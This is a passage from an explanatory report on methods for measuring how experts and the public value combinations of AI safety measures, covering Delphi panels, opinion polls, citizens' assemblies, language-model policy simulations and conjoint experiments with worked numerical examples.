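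Counting how many experts picked both measures in a pair would need no new survey. A list of ten measures contains 45 pairs, so the 76 lists contain 3,420. There are 351 possible pairs, so on average fewer than ten experts picked each one. That is enough to find a few very common or very rare combinations, though some will look unusual only by chance.

Pairs of measures can also be common for reasons unrelated to how the measures work together. Suppose half of a panel fears biological weapons and picks both a filter for dangerous requests and a technique that removes dangerous knowledge from the model. The other half fears bias and picks neither. The two measures would appear together far more often than by chance, even though either one might make the other nearly redundant.

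Comparing each expert's list with her own ratings avoids this problem. If an expert's values are additive, her best ten are the ten measures she values most, so she should never leave out a measure that she rated higher, for all four risks, than one she included. If she does, either she thinks the measures interact or she answered carelessly. Asking her again a few weeks later would help to distinguish these, since careless mistakes are unlikely to repeat exactly. The test would miss many cases, because a five-point scale produces a lot of ties, and it wouldn't show how large an interaction is. It also wouldn't measure burdens, since a prohibition on high-stakes applications and a safety drill each take one of the ten places, though a company would find the prohibition far harder to bear.

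### How a Delphi panel works

In an ordinary survey, experts answer once and alone, so some of their disagreement may come from misunderstanding a question or from not having heard a good argument. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the Delphi method at RAND, an American research institute, in the early 1950s to let experts learn from one another without meeting in person. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes a large recent Delphi study, run from MIT and the University of Queensland, with 272 experts from 37 countries.

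1. The organisers chose the experts. Each needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of research, and rated only the risks she knew about.
2. In the first round, in September 2025, the experts gave their ratings and could add their reasons.
3. The organisers removed the names, drew charts of the ratings, summarised the reasons and sent all of this to everyone.
4. In the second round, in October, each expert found her earlier answers already filled in and could change them or leave them.
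5. The organisers repeated this in November with the second-round results.
6. They then checked for consensus on some of the questions, such as who is responsible for dealing with a risk. They declared consensus if at least 90% of the answers were within one point of the median (the middle answer) and more than 60% were exactly on it. With a median of 4 and 100 experts, at least 90 had to answer 3, 4 or 5, and more than 60 had to answer 4.

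In a Delphi panel, anonymity stops a junior researcher from deferring to a famous professor, but she can still see that most people disagree with her and move towards them. The panel may therefore converge because its members have learned something or because they dislike standing apart. The best way to find out which is to read the reasons people give for changing their answers.

Some experts also dropped out, with 214 of the 272 (79%) completing all three rounds. If those who leave think differently from those who stay, the average changes even though nobody has changed their mind. Suppose 16 experts give a measure an average rating of 2.5 and eight others give it 4, so the panel's average is 3. If those eight then leave, the average falls to 2.5, which a reader could easily mistake for growing scepticism.

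### Audits in theory and in Washington

*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a Delphi study by three RAND researchers. In three rounds in January and February 2025, they asked American experts about 11 categories of legal and policy measures. The experts were not optimistic about most of the categories, and they became more sceptical about the feasibility of most of them over the course of the study. They considered incentives to find and disclose risks and voluntary safety standards the most promising, and mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors the least promising.

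It is unclear how many panelists stayed to the end. The RAND summary by Romanosky and colleagues gives the size of the panel as 24 but doesn't say how many finished. ThinkTankWeekly's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026), a short digest of the study, gives a figure of 16. If 24 people began and 16 finished, a third of the panel left, and departures alone could account for some of the increase in scepticism. The digest may also be wrong, since it differs from the RAND summary on the results too. It reports that the experts considered nearly all the categories desirable and doubted only their feasibility, while the RAND summary reports that they were unsure of both for most categories.

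The RAND panel placed mandatory audits near the bottom, while in the survey by Uuk and colleagues more experts chose audits than any other measure. The two groups may not have disagreed about audits, because they worked from different assumptions. Uuk and colleagues told their experts to assume that the law required audits and that a competent regulator enforced it. The RAND panel had to consider whether such a law was feasible in the United States, and it thought comprehensive federal action unlikely for the next five to ten years.

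An expert can rank the same measures in opposite orders depending on whether she is asked to assume that they are in force or to allow for their chances of adoption. Suppose she thinks that well-enforced mandatory audits would prevent ten serious incidents a year and that a voluntary disclosure scheme would prevent two. She also thinks that the audits have a 10% chance of becoming law and the scheme an 80% chance of starting. If she assumes that both are in force, she ranks audits first. If she allows for their chances of adoption, she ranks the scheme first, because it prevents an expected 1.6 incidents a year and audits prevent 1. A legislator deciding how to vote on audits should use the first pair of numbers, because whether they become law is partly up to her, while a charity deciding where to spend its campaign money should use the second.

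Judgements about politics also go out of date faster than judgements about how well audits work. The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 are the kind of mandatory rule the panel thought least promising, although it was more hopeful about state governments than the federal government. If researchers rate effectiveness and political prospects separately, they need to update only the political rating after each election, instead of redoing a combined one.

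### A bundle with unknown contents

Saeri and colleagues are unusual in estimating the effect of a package of safety measures. They asked experts about 24 kinds of risk from AI. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic (for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses). The experts did this twice, first assuming that organisations and governments would carry on as they were and add no new measures against AI risks, and then assuming "pragmatic mitigations", meaning that they would make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address the risks. The difference between an expert's two answers is that expert's forecast of what those efforts would achieve.

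The panel expected the safety measures to reduce the risks considerably. The average probability of catastrophe fell from 21.5% to 12% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks, and from 16.6% to 7% for harm from competition between developers. These reductions are almost the same in percentage points, but the last is the largest in proportion, at more than half. The probability remained at 5% or more for all 24 risks.

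These forecasts are for the whole bundle, so nobody has to add up the values of single measures, but the bundle's contents were only loosely specified. Saeri and colleagues kept the description short because they feared that details, such as a percentage of GDP to be spent, would anchor respondents to numbers whose practical meaning was unclear. They acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies. If one pictured mandatory audits with large fines and another pictured voluntary standards, the average of their forecasts isn't a forecast for any single policy a parliament could vote on.

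The forecasts can't be divided among individual measures either. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which mitigations would work or what they would cost, and they propose a separate Delphi study on those questions. They are also cautious about why the largest risks fell the most, since those risks may be easier to reduce or may have had further to fall. The forecast risk levels may also be too high, because specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters do. If both of an expert's answers are too high, the estimated reduction may be too large.

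The panel assigned most of the responsibility for dealing with the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. It rated AI users and the people affected by AI as the most vulnerable.

### Packages scored by a language model

Human experts can only judge a few packages. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, use a language model to judge thousands. They studied three harms that generative AI might cause through the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. Members of the public had suggested measures against each harm. There were 31 for political manipulation alone, which makes just over two billion possible packages. Each package receives a score:

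score = α × (harm prevented) − β × (cost) + γ × (public support).

The weights α, β and γ are for the policymaker to choose, according to how much she cares about each part.

To estimate the harm a package would prevent, a language model rewrites three short stories about the harm as if the package were in force. A model then rates how severe and widespread the harm is in the old and new versions. The research team, which includes specialists in law, policy and journalism, rated the cost of each measure from 1 to 3, or 4 if they considered it legally or technically unworkable. Public support is based on ordinary people's ratings of each measure. Two billion packages are too many to score, so the researchers search with a genetic algorithm. It starts with random packages (about 200 for political manipulation), combines parts of those that score well, makes small random changes, and repeats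 this until the scores stop improving.

The model scores the effect of a package as a whole, so this part of the score can reflect interactions between measures. The cost of a package is the sum of its measures' costs, which leaves out any saving when two measures rely on the same tests or paperwork. Public support is the average for the measures in the package, so adding a popular measure can lower it. People gave 19.74 points out of 21 to a rule that news publishers should be open about using AI, and 14.66 to a rule that social media companies should give users more control over their newsfeeds. A package with both rules gets 17.20, less than the first rule alone, even though people liked both. Barnett and colleagues chose the average so that the program could not raise the score just by selecting everything, but the average penalises any measure less popular than the average of those already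 in the package.

The best packages were of very different sizes, depending on the weights. The figures below are averages for the three harms.

| Weights | Measures in the best package | Fall in severity, on a scale from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm, cost and support equal | 1 | 1.28 |
| Harm 50%, cost 25%, support 25% | 5 | 1.58 |
| Harm only | 11 | 1.76 |

In the rewritten stories, one measure achieves almost three-quarters of what eleven achieve. This may be because a language model asked to rewrite a story with a new policy in force tends to write one in which the policy works, whatever the policy is. The researchers could test this by giving the model a few useless measures and seeing whether the stories still improved. If the result holds as a forecast, the measures are strong substitutes, and a government could adopt one or two and stop there.

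Barnett and colleagues compared the model's ratings of stories with those of 109 Americans. The correlation was 0.79 for severity, 0.71 for how many people the harm affects and 0.62 for plausibility, where 1 would be a perfect match. So the model predicts fairly well how bad a story will seem to ordinary people on average. The correlations have no bearing on whether a policy would really lead to the happier version of the story. Barnett and colleagues say that they measure *perceived* harm reduction, and they recommend the method only for finding policies that deserve closer study.

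Other researchers, including some in medicine, have built Delphi panels entirely out of language models. Each copy of the model plays a different expert, reads a summary of the other answers and revises its own. Such a panel is cheap to run, and its members don't drop out. But agreement among them is weak evidence, because copies of one model have learned from the same texts and are likely to make the same mistakes. Barnett and colleagues note that language models are better at reproducing averages and norms than the views of particular groups. A model also has no release to delay and no trade secrets to lose, so when it plays a developer, its answer about an acceptable burden is only a prediction of what a developer would answer.

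Language models may be more useful for choosing which questions to ask people. A list of 27 measures yields 378 questions about single measures and pairs, which is too many for one expert but easy for a model. A human panel could then judge a few dozen pairs that the model picks out as likely to interact. The panel should also judge some pairs that the model rated unimportant, to catch interactions it missed.

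## Opinion polls and citizens' assemblies

Pollsters ask the public directly which AI safety measures it wants. Many of their questions deal with a single measure and mention no burden.

### Support for one measure at a time

In June 2026 the polling company Verasight asked 1,690 American adults about three possible rules, in a poll it sponsored itself. According to Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89% would require companies to publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems, 89% would require independent review before deployment, and 80% would let the federal government block a system found to pose a risk.

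The poll doesn't show which of these rules a legislator with time for only one should choose. Disclosure and review tie at 89% support, and the gap in strong support (55% and 53%) is smaller than the margin of error. The blocking power comes third, with 45% strongly in favour, but some people may like the power and distrust the government that would hold it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of data on AI, includes an international survey in which 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. That was the lowest share in any country surveyed.

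The question about blocking also assumes that somebody has already found the risk. *National Tracking Poll #2605066* (2026), published by ARI, an American advocacy group on AI policy, makes a similar assumption. It asked Republican voters whether the government should be able to delay a release if national security experts had determined that the system posed a serious threat, and 81% said yes. Without reliable tests, nobody would know when to use such a power. These answers therefore measure the value of a blocking power when good testing already exists, which may be much more than its value without testing.

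Verasight's respondents had to support or oppose each rule because the four-point scale had no "not sure" option. The full questionnaire, Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), did let people say they were unsure on another question. Asked whether the government or the developer Anthropic was better placed to judge if a model was safe, 56% said they didn't know enough to have an opinion. In AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), a poll from a week earlier, respondents were asked about a bill to make companies test their most powerful systems before release. They were given an argument on each side and could answer "not sure"; 71% supported the bill, 13% opposed it and 16% were unsure. Opposition was close to Verasight's 11%, so much of the difference between Verasight's 89% support and the 71% here may consist of people who had no firm view.

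Verasight's figures imply that at least 58% of people support all three rules, since at most 11% + 11% + 20% = 42% oppose at least one. But Verasight asked about each rule separately. Someone who would accept the delay from any one rule might vote against a law that contained all three, as might someone who thinks disclosure makes independent review unnecessary.

### Choices between two policies

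A forced choice makes respondents give up one policy to get another. The AI Policy Institute, an American non-profit, designed and ran a poll of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 that compared three approaches to AI in pairs.

| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |

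Under "no regulation", users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity and AI model producers would face no new rules. Under the standards option, companies would have to adopt safety and security measures, including guardrails to stop AI from helping make bioweapons or evading human control. The ban would make it illegal to build systems more powerful than today's until research had proved them safe.

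Together, the three results give a consistent ranking of standards first, a ban second and no regulation last. They are more informative than three separate support ratings would be, since the ban's 63% and 21% come from the same sample. But they don't measure how strongly voters hold these preferences, because a voter who thinks standards slightly better than a ban gives the same answer as one who thinks a ban would be disastrous.

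The options also describe what standards would prevent but not their drawbacks. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) says these central questions include the counterargument to regulation, but the three choices don't mention higher prices, delays or slower innovation. Support for oversight was lower on the poll's questions that did mention such drawbacks. Support for government testing of advanced models was 59% after respondents had read that critics feared it would slow American AI development. In 2023, the institute had the polling company YouGov repeat some of the institute's questions, and the results were similar. This is reassuring about the institute's sample, but it doesn't test the wording, since YouGov used the same words.

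Some polls mention a drawback of stricter AI rules, most often the loss of America's lead to China. According to *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026), a majority of the 2,702 registered voters polled by Change Research in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if they might mean ceding the lead. Swartz, who works for the polling company, names no outside client and gives neither the percentages nor the exact question. *Survey Of 1,000 Registered Voters* (Napolitan News Service, 2026) includes its question, which asked in March whether the bigger risk was limited regulation of AI companies or strict rules that might let a country like China take the lead. Only 43% chose limited regulation, and 33% chose strict rules. Because the question asks people to compare two dangers, their answers are partly forecasts.

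Neither question specified how likely the loss of the lead would be. One voter may choose strict rules because she thinks the lead is safe, and another because she would gladly give it up. To tell these voters apart, a pollster would have to state the size of the loss, such as six months of the lead, and vary it between respondents, as researchers do in choice experiments.

A question that names attractive benefits of innovation can produce the opposite result. Stanford HAI also covers a 21-country survey by Ipsos and Google, which sells AI. In that survey, 58% prioritized advances in science and medicine through AI innovation, and 41% chose protecting industries through regulation. The question linked innovation to medicine, whereas the AI Policy Institute's question linked regulation to bioweapons. Because the two publics answered questions about different benefits, the headline figures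 alone don't show that they wanted opposite things.

### The menu effect

Support for a policy can depend on the alternative offered. Pollsters can show this by changing the alternative while keeping the policy the same. The AI Policy Institute did this with a ban on new data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI, by giving respondents three choices in a row.

1. They could allow data centres in their community with no AI-specific regulation, or not allow them. The ban won by 57% to 21%, with 22% unsure.
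2. They could allow data centres without regulation or allow them with "AI guardrails". Guardrails won by 73% to 6%.
3. They could ban data centres or allow them with guardrails. Guardrails won by 47% to 38%, and 15% were unsure.

The first and third choices used the same wording for the ban, so the 19-point fall in support comes from the different alternative or from where the two questions appeared in the survey. The fall was almost equal among Democrats (from 63% to 44%), Republicans (49% to 29%) and independents (59% to 41%). Support for the ban on more powerful AI fell even further, from 63% when the alternative was no regulation to 21% when it was standards.

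*Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026), a press release from the AI Policy Institute, overstates the result when it says that the same data centre gets majority support once it comes with guardrails. The large majorities come from the second choice, in which respondents could not refuse the data centre. When they could refuse it, 47% accepted it, and Democrats split evenly, with 44% accepting and 44% refusing. The guardrails "could include" safety requirements, security standards, transparency rules and protection against extreme risks, along with job protections such as retraining, so some respondents may have accepted the data centre for the sake of the retraining.

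The poll can't show whether guardrails and a ban are substitutes, meaning that the pair is worth less than the two separate values added up. People dropped one when they could have the other, but no respondent was offered both. Two invented residents illustrate why the three choices can't settle the question. The numbers are what each policy is worth to them compared with an unregulated data centre.

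| | Ban alone | Guardrails alone | Ban and guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident A | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Resident B | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

Resident A dislikes the noise of a data centre and separately worries about AI-made weapons, so her values are additive. Resident B dislikes the data centre only because she distrusts unregulated AI, and once there are rules she would rather have the jobs it brings. For her the measures are strong substitutes, with an interaction of 2.5 − 5 = −2.5. If both residents assume that a ban would leave AI itself unregulated, they give identical answers to all three of the institute's questions. They choose the ban over an unregulated data centre, but prefer guardrails to the ban.

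A fourth question would tell Residents A and B apart: would you want the data centre if AI guardrails applied everywhere anyway? A would refuse it and B would accept it. Even this is hard to infer from the poll, because the ban option doesn't specify whether AI systems elsewhere would have guardrails.

Other polls give some reason to think there are many people like Resident B. Axios (2026) reported research by Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises leading AI companies, which found that few opponents of data centres live near one. Axios took this as a sign that opposition to data centres expresses broader anger about AI. If so, rules for AI would address much of the same complaint as a ban on data centres. However, AI guardrails do nothing about local problems such as noise and electricity bills, and opposition is widespread when pollsters offer no alternative. Annenberg Public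 Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) puts it at 61% of American adults in June and July 2026, up 12 points from four months earlier. That is close to the 57% who chose a ban over unregulated data centres, perhaps because people asked only about data centres assume that no special rules would apply.

Question order might also have contributed to the fall. The published results don't mark these questions as going to only part of the sample, so respondents apparently made the third choice right after the second, and some of the 73% who had picked guardrails may have stuck with that answer. Asking randomly chosen halves of the sample different questions avoids this. Verasight did so for a proposal to transfer half of AI companies' stock to a public fund. Support was 64% in the half who read that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed it and 69% in the half who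 read that "a Senator" had, a difference that chance could produce in groups of about 850.

Despite these doubts, the data-centre questions, unlike a plain support rating, give a rough measure of how much people value a package of AI rules. They test whether people would accept a data centre nearby in exchange for the rules. If the same people answered both questions, at least 19% of voters preferred no data centre to an unregulated one but no longer chose the ban when guardrails were offered. Most of them presumably valued the guardrails more than keeping the data centre out.

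### Limited picks, best-worst choices and points

Pollsters can also make people set priorities by limiting how many measures they may choose. Anthropic (2026) published a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans that YouGov conducted for it in late 2025. Asked what should happen so that AI development serves humanity, each respondent could choose three actions. Of the respondents, 47% chose holding companies legally liable for harm, 44% putting safety before growth, 29% independent watchdogs with real power, and 27% slowing development for safety. Verasight's 89% for independent review and Anthropic's 29% for independent watchdogs may reflect much the same opinion, with most people wanting an outside check on AI companies but most of them wanting other measures more.

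When respondents can choose more than one answer, the percentages depend on whether the pollster counts answers or respondents. In a Swiss survey in the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), respondents chose up to two priorities for AI policy. The protection of personal data received 36.4% of the answers, but 68% of respondents chose it, because most gave two answers.

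Ranking a whole list gives more information than picking three, but it becomes tiring beyond six or seven items. *Best-worst choice* is easier because the respondent sees only a few measures at a time and marks the most and least important. For Australia's six proposed duties, ten sets of three are enough for each duty to appear five times and each pair to appear together twice. A duty's score is the number of times the respondent marked it most important minus the number of times she marked it least important, divided by five. If she marked independent evaluation most important in four sets and never least important, it scores 0.8.

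Best-worst scores always add up to zero, because respondents pick one best and one worst measure from each set. Someone who thinks all six duties are essential can therefore have the same scores as someone who thinks they are all a waste of money. The scores rank measures by importance and roughly indicate the gaps between them, but they don't show whether even the top measure is worth its burden.

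In a points question, the respondent divides a fixed budget, usually 100 points, among the measures. If she gives audits 40 and incident reporting 10, she is claiming that audits matter four times as much. The method is quick and shows the relative weight of each measure, but many people choose round numbers or spread their points evenly.

All of these methods force people to set priorities, but they give each measure one number, as if its value didn't depend on the rest of the package. The official in the earlier example valued thresholds alone at 1, audits alone at 3 and both together at 10. If she judged each measure alone, she would give audits 75 points and thresholds 25. If she judged each by how much value the full package would lose without it, the losses would be 9 for audits and 7 for thresholds, so she would split her points 56 to 44, even though her preferences hadn't changed.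 Neither split shows that the package is worth two and a half times the sum of its parts.

### Deliberation

Most people who answer polls about AI rules haven't thought much about the rules. Deliberative methods first give participants information and time for discussion. In a *deliberative poll*, a random sample of people answer questions, read briefing materials, talk in small groups, question experts and then answer the original questions again. A *citizens' assembly* is usually smaller, meets for longer and writes recommendations.

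Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 deliberative poll on the proposals in Colorado's AI law, which covers systems that help make decisions about people in areas such as work, healthcare and housing. The lab compared 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado with control groups of 273 and 67 people. Control groups are important because opinion may change for other reasons, such as a scandal in the news. If support for a rule rose from 60% to 70% among participants and from 60% to 66% in the control group, the deliberation would account for only four of the ten points. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) covers a forum on chatbots that the lab held with Meta.

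A workshop held on 20 December 2024 by vTaiwan, a Taiwanese project for public consultation on digital policy, measured how participants' views on individual statements changed. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports that 53.1% of them changed their position on whether AI companies should disclose their algorithms and data, and 30.0% on whether the market should deal with AI's effects on industry. Views on disclosure may have been less settled because it is a technical question that few people had considered before. These figures count changes in either direction, so the average position could have stayed almost the same even if many participants changed theirs.

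A Swiss citizens' assembly followed the EPFL survey. EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, wrote to 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. Of the 734 people who answered, 177 were willing to attend, and the organisers drew 40 of them by weighted lottery. The volunteers were more educated than the other respondents and less often on the political right, and the lottery only partly corrected this. The 40 met for four days in November 2025. They heard a professor from EPFL's AI centre, two members of parliament and other speakers, grouped their concerns into eight clusters, cut these to five issues, and wrote 20 proposals.

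The participants left with a more favourable view of AI on average, and rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. They still asked for new laws, a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and labels for human-made work, so their change in attitude was a poor guide to the rules they wanted.

On the last day, participants discussed competing proposals and voted where necessary to keep two for each issue. Proposals therefore competed only with others on the same issue, and participants did not have to choose between, say, an audit body and research funding. But they had combined some measures before voting. One proposal joins legislation on responsible use with an independent body that would check compliance against criteria for a label. An audit body would have little to do without a law to enforce, so the proposal accounts for an interaction that a questionnaire on separate measures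 would have missed.

In Snohomish County, Washington State, 29 randomly selected residents spent about 40 hours over three weekends in spring 2026 working on rules for the county's own use of AI. They heard from academics, a councillor, people from the technology industry and a former Norwegian prime minister. According to *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* (2026), an article by Mehr Demokratie, a German association that campaigns for more citizen participation, the aim was to develop workable recommendations together rather than hold majority votes on single positions. The residents' recommendations included human responsibility for decisions about people's rights, disclosure of which systems the county uses, regular independent reviews, and pilot projects before wider use.

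A joint list like this comes closer to a valued package than any of the polls, since people who had discussed all of its parts agreed to it. It doesn't show how much they would give up for it, or which parts they would keep if the county could afford only half. The council received the report in July and has agreed to respond, but it doesn't have to adopt all of it. If it adopts the pilot projects without the independent reviews, it will have to judge for itself whether the pilots have succeeded.

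## Conjoint and discrete choice experiments

Choice experiments try to find out which parts of a package, such as the Snohomish County residents' list, people would give up first, and in exchange for what. Respondents make a series of choices between two packages, and the researcher varies what the packages contain. Respondents don't have to rate or price any measure, because the researcher estimates how much they value each measure from how often they choose packages that include it.

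Political scientists usually call this method a conjoint experiment, and economists call it a discrete choice experiment. *From Prompts to Preferences* (Brauner, 2026), which describes free software for running such studies, treats the two as the same. Because people judge measures in combination, the method seems a natural way to find which measures are complements or substitutes. Few studies of AI have used it for that, and an experiment can easily miss interactions if the researcher hasn't planned for them.

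### Building the experiment

Suppose a regulator wants to know how citizens weigh audits and incident reports against slower releases. The researcher first chooses the *features*, which are the things that differ between packages, and the *levels* that each feature can take. Here the features are audits (required or not), incident reports (required or not) and the delay to new models (none, one, two or six weeks). That makes 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 possible packages. A computer draws two of them at random for each question, so a respondent might see this:

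| | Package 1 | Package 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Audit before release | Required | Not required |
| Incident reports to the government | Not required | Required |
| Delay to new models | 2 weeks | 1 week |

She picks one, sees another random pair, and goes on for perhaps five to eleven rounds.

Randomly drawing the measures in each package matters because real policies usually bundle them. A country that requires audits probably requires much else, so a citizen's opinion of its rules reveals little about their view of audits. In the experiment, packages with and without audits have the same mix of delays and reporting rules, apart from chance, so if people choose packages with audits more often, the audits are the reason.

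Respondents can't keep many features in mind at once. Brauner's software allows at most six because fatigue rises sharply beyond that. Some people look at only one or two features, and someone who never reads the line about delay will seem willing to accept any delay.

### Two ways to analyse the choices

The simplest analysis is to calculate the *marginal mean* of each level, which is the share of packages with that level that people chose. When people must pick one of two packages, the overall average is always 50%. If they chose 55% of the packages with audits and 45% of those without, the difference of 10 percentage points is the *average marginal component effect*, or average effect for short. It measures how much including audits raises a package's chance of being chosen, averaged over everything else the packages might contain.

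Counting requires no theory of how people choose, but the result depends on the other features in the study. If the longest delay were two years instead of six weeks, people would choose mainly based on delay, and the average effect of audits would shrink even though people's opinions of audits had not changed.

The second analysis starts from a theory called *random utility*. Each package has a utility made up of two parts, V + ε. V is the part that depends on the listed features, and ε covers everything the researcher can't observe, such as a passing mood or a misread line. In the invented study, V might be

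V = 0.6 × audits + 0.3 × reports − 0.1 × weeks of delay,

where audits and reports count as 1 if required and 0 if not. People choose the package with the higher total. Under the usual assumption about how ε varies, this gives the *logit* formula for the probability of choosing package 1:

P(1) = exp(V₁) ÷ (exp(V₁) + exp(V₂)).

Package 1 in the table above has V = 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, and package 2 has V = 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so the formula predicts that 55% of people choose package 1. If two packages have equal V, it predicts that half choose each, and if their V differs by 2, it predicts that 88% choose the one with the higher V. In a real study, the researcher starts with the choices people made and uses a computer to find the coefficients (0.6, 0.3 and −0.1 here) that best fit them.

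### From coefficients to weeks and dollars

A feature that measures burden turns the coefficients into amounts. Audits add 0.6 to V and each week of delay takes away 0.1, so six weeks of delay exactly cancel an audit. The average respondent's willingness to pay for audits is therefore six weeks, and for incident reports it is three. The general formula is

willingness to pay = −(coefficient of the measure) ÷ (coefficient of the burden).

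The calculation is the same if the burden is a monthly price in dollars. Dividing also cancels out differences in how carelessly people answer. Suppose a second group has the same preferences but answers more carelessly, so that chance plays twice as large a part in its choices. All its coefficients will be half as large (0.3, 0.15 and −0.05), which could look like indifference, but 0.3 ÷ 0.05 is still six weeks.

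Some researchers code a yes-or-no feature as +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. Moving from no to yes then covers two steps, so the coefficient for audits would be 0.3 instead of 0.6. Without a correction, the regulator would conclude that audits were worth three weeks of delay instead of six. *Destination Drone* (2026), a study of Japanese consumers' choices about drone deliveries, doubles such coefficients before dividing by the cost. The result can also be wrong if researchers assume that every unit of burden counts the same, so that the sixth week of delay bothers people no more than the first. *Destination Drone* estimates separate coefficients for several delivery prices and then assumes a straight line through them.

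Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, ran a choice experiment with 1,999 American users of AI assistants. Each made six choices between two subscription plans, with the option of taking neither. The plans differed in price, whether staff reviewed conversations, whether the company trained its models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Users were willing to pay the most to avoid human review of their conversations, an average of $11.20 a month, and more when the task was sensitive.

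Although these are privacy features, the result also matters for safety rules. If a law required staff to check suspicious conversations for signs of misuse, users would bear a burden much like the one Zou priced. How much they would mind is uncertain, because Zou's plans gave no safety reason for the reviews. The $11.20 may also be too high, since only about a third of the ChatGPT users in the sample had a paid plan and people spend hypothetical money more freely than real money. Zou also left out the choices of people who took neither plan, so the figure shows how users compare plans, not whether they would buy one.

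These formulas can detect an interaction only if the researcher includes a term for it. With the coefficients above, audits and reports together are worth 6 + 3 = 9 weeks, because the formula adds their separate values whatever respondents answer. To test whether the values can simply be added, the researcher has to include a term such as audits × reports, which counts only when a package has both. If the estimated coefficient on that term were 0.3, the pair would be worth 12 weeks.

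### Safety or innovation in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg ran their experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The proposals for regulating AI varied in purpose (strengthening people's safety against AI harms or strengthening technological innovation), developer (governments or technology firms) and scope (national or international). Each participant made nine choices, three each about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare.

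People chose about 56% of the proposals that put safety first and 44% of those that put innovation first. This 12-point gap was about four times as large as the gaps on the other two features, where people slightly preferred governments to firms and international rules to national ones. The gap understates how often people chose safety over innovation, because both proposals had the same purpose in about 43% of the pairs, and those pairs always split evenly. When the purposes differed, the figures imply that people chose safety about 61% of the time.

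The average effects, in percentage points, differed greatly between countries. An asterisk marks a difference small enough to be due to chance.

| | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4* |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0* | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
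| India | 3.0* | 1.6* | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3* | 10.5 | −4.0 |

Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may give more weight to growth because their countries have large AI sectors and are at an earlier stage of economic development. The combined gap of 12 points is based on about 2,000 respondents from each of the seven countries. Weighting the countries by population would make the gap much smaller, because the preference is weak in China and India, which have far more people than the other five together.

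The preferences about who should make the rules are less secure than the one about safety. People chose the proposal that came first 56% of the time, a larger effect than the type of rule-maker had, though the order was random, so this favoured neither type. The preference for governments was also about four points stronger in the second set of three choices than in the first, and three points stronger in the third than in the first. It averaged only about three points over all three sets, so respondents must have started out nearly indifferent and come to prefer governments later.

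People may have worked out what they thought by choosing, or the earlier topics may have influenced them. *Justifying Privacy Intrusions through AI Policy Trade-offs* (An and Zhu, 2026) registers an experiment to test whether making such choices changes people's priorities. Under the plan, about 2,000 people rate the importance of efficiency, safety and privacy in AI traffic systems twice. Between the two ratings, 1,800 of them choose between systems that trade these goals against each other, and the other 200 only read a neutral description. The registration lists no results yet.

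Lundgren and Tallberg predict the popularity of all eight possible proposals by adding up the separate effects of the features. On that basis, people would choose an international, government-made, safety-first proposal about 59% of the time, and a national, industry-made, innovation-first one about 41%. Because this method ignores interactions between features, they also needed to test for them. None of the three interactions between pairs of features was statistically significant. The largest, between safety and government, was 1.3 points. When the analysis allowed all three features to interact, it rose to 2.3 points for national rules and was statistically significant, but one such result among seven tests may well be chance.

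They conclude that adding the features' separate effects is a reasonable approximation. That holds for predicting which proposal wins, because safety matters so much more than the other features. But the interactions themselves are estimated less precisely. The margin of error around the 1.3 points runs from roughly −0.3 to 2.9, and the upper end is as large as the average preference for governments over firms. If the true interaction were that large, people would care about three times as much who makes safety rules as who makes innovation rules.

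The layout may also have made additive answers more likely. Respondents saw the proposals as tables with one feature per row, and Brauner warns that tables can lead people to judge each feature separately rather than the whole. One remedy is to describe each package in a paragraph, which Brauner's software does with a language model. A researcher could show the same packages to some people as tables and to others as paragraphs, and check whether the interactions are larger with paragraphs.

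Even if these three features were found to be additive, that wouldn't show that audits and thresholds are. "Safety" is a goal that any number of measures could serve, and governments and firms are the bodies that would adopt them. The proposals also included no price or delay, which probably matters. In *Preferences over AI Regulation*, Gallego and Kuo surveyed people in six countries in 2024 and presented arguments about the risks of AI, the costs of regulation and the alternatives to government rules. In most policy areas, mentioning the costs lowered support for regulation more than any other argument did.

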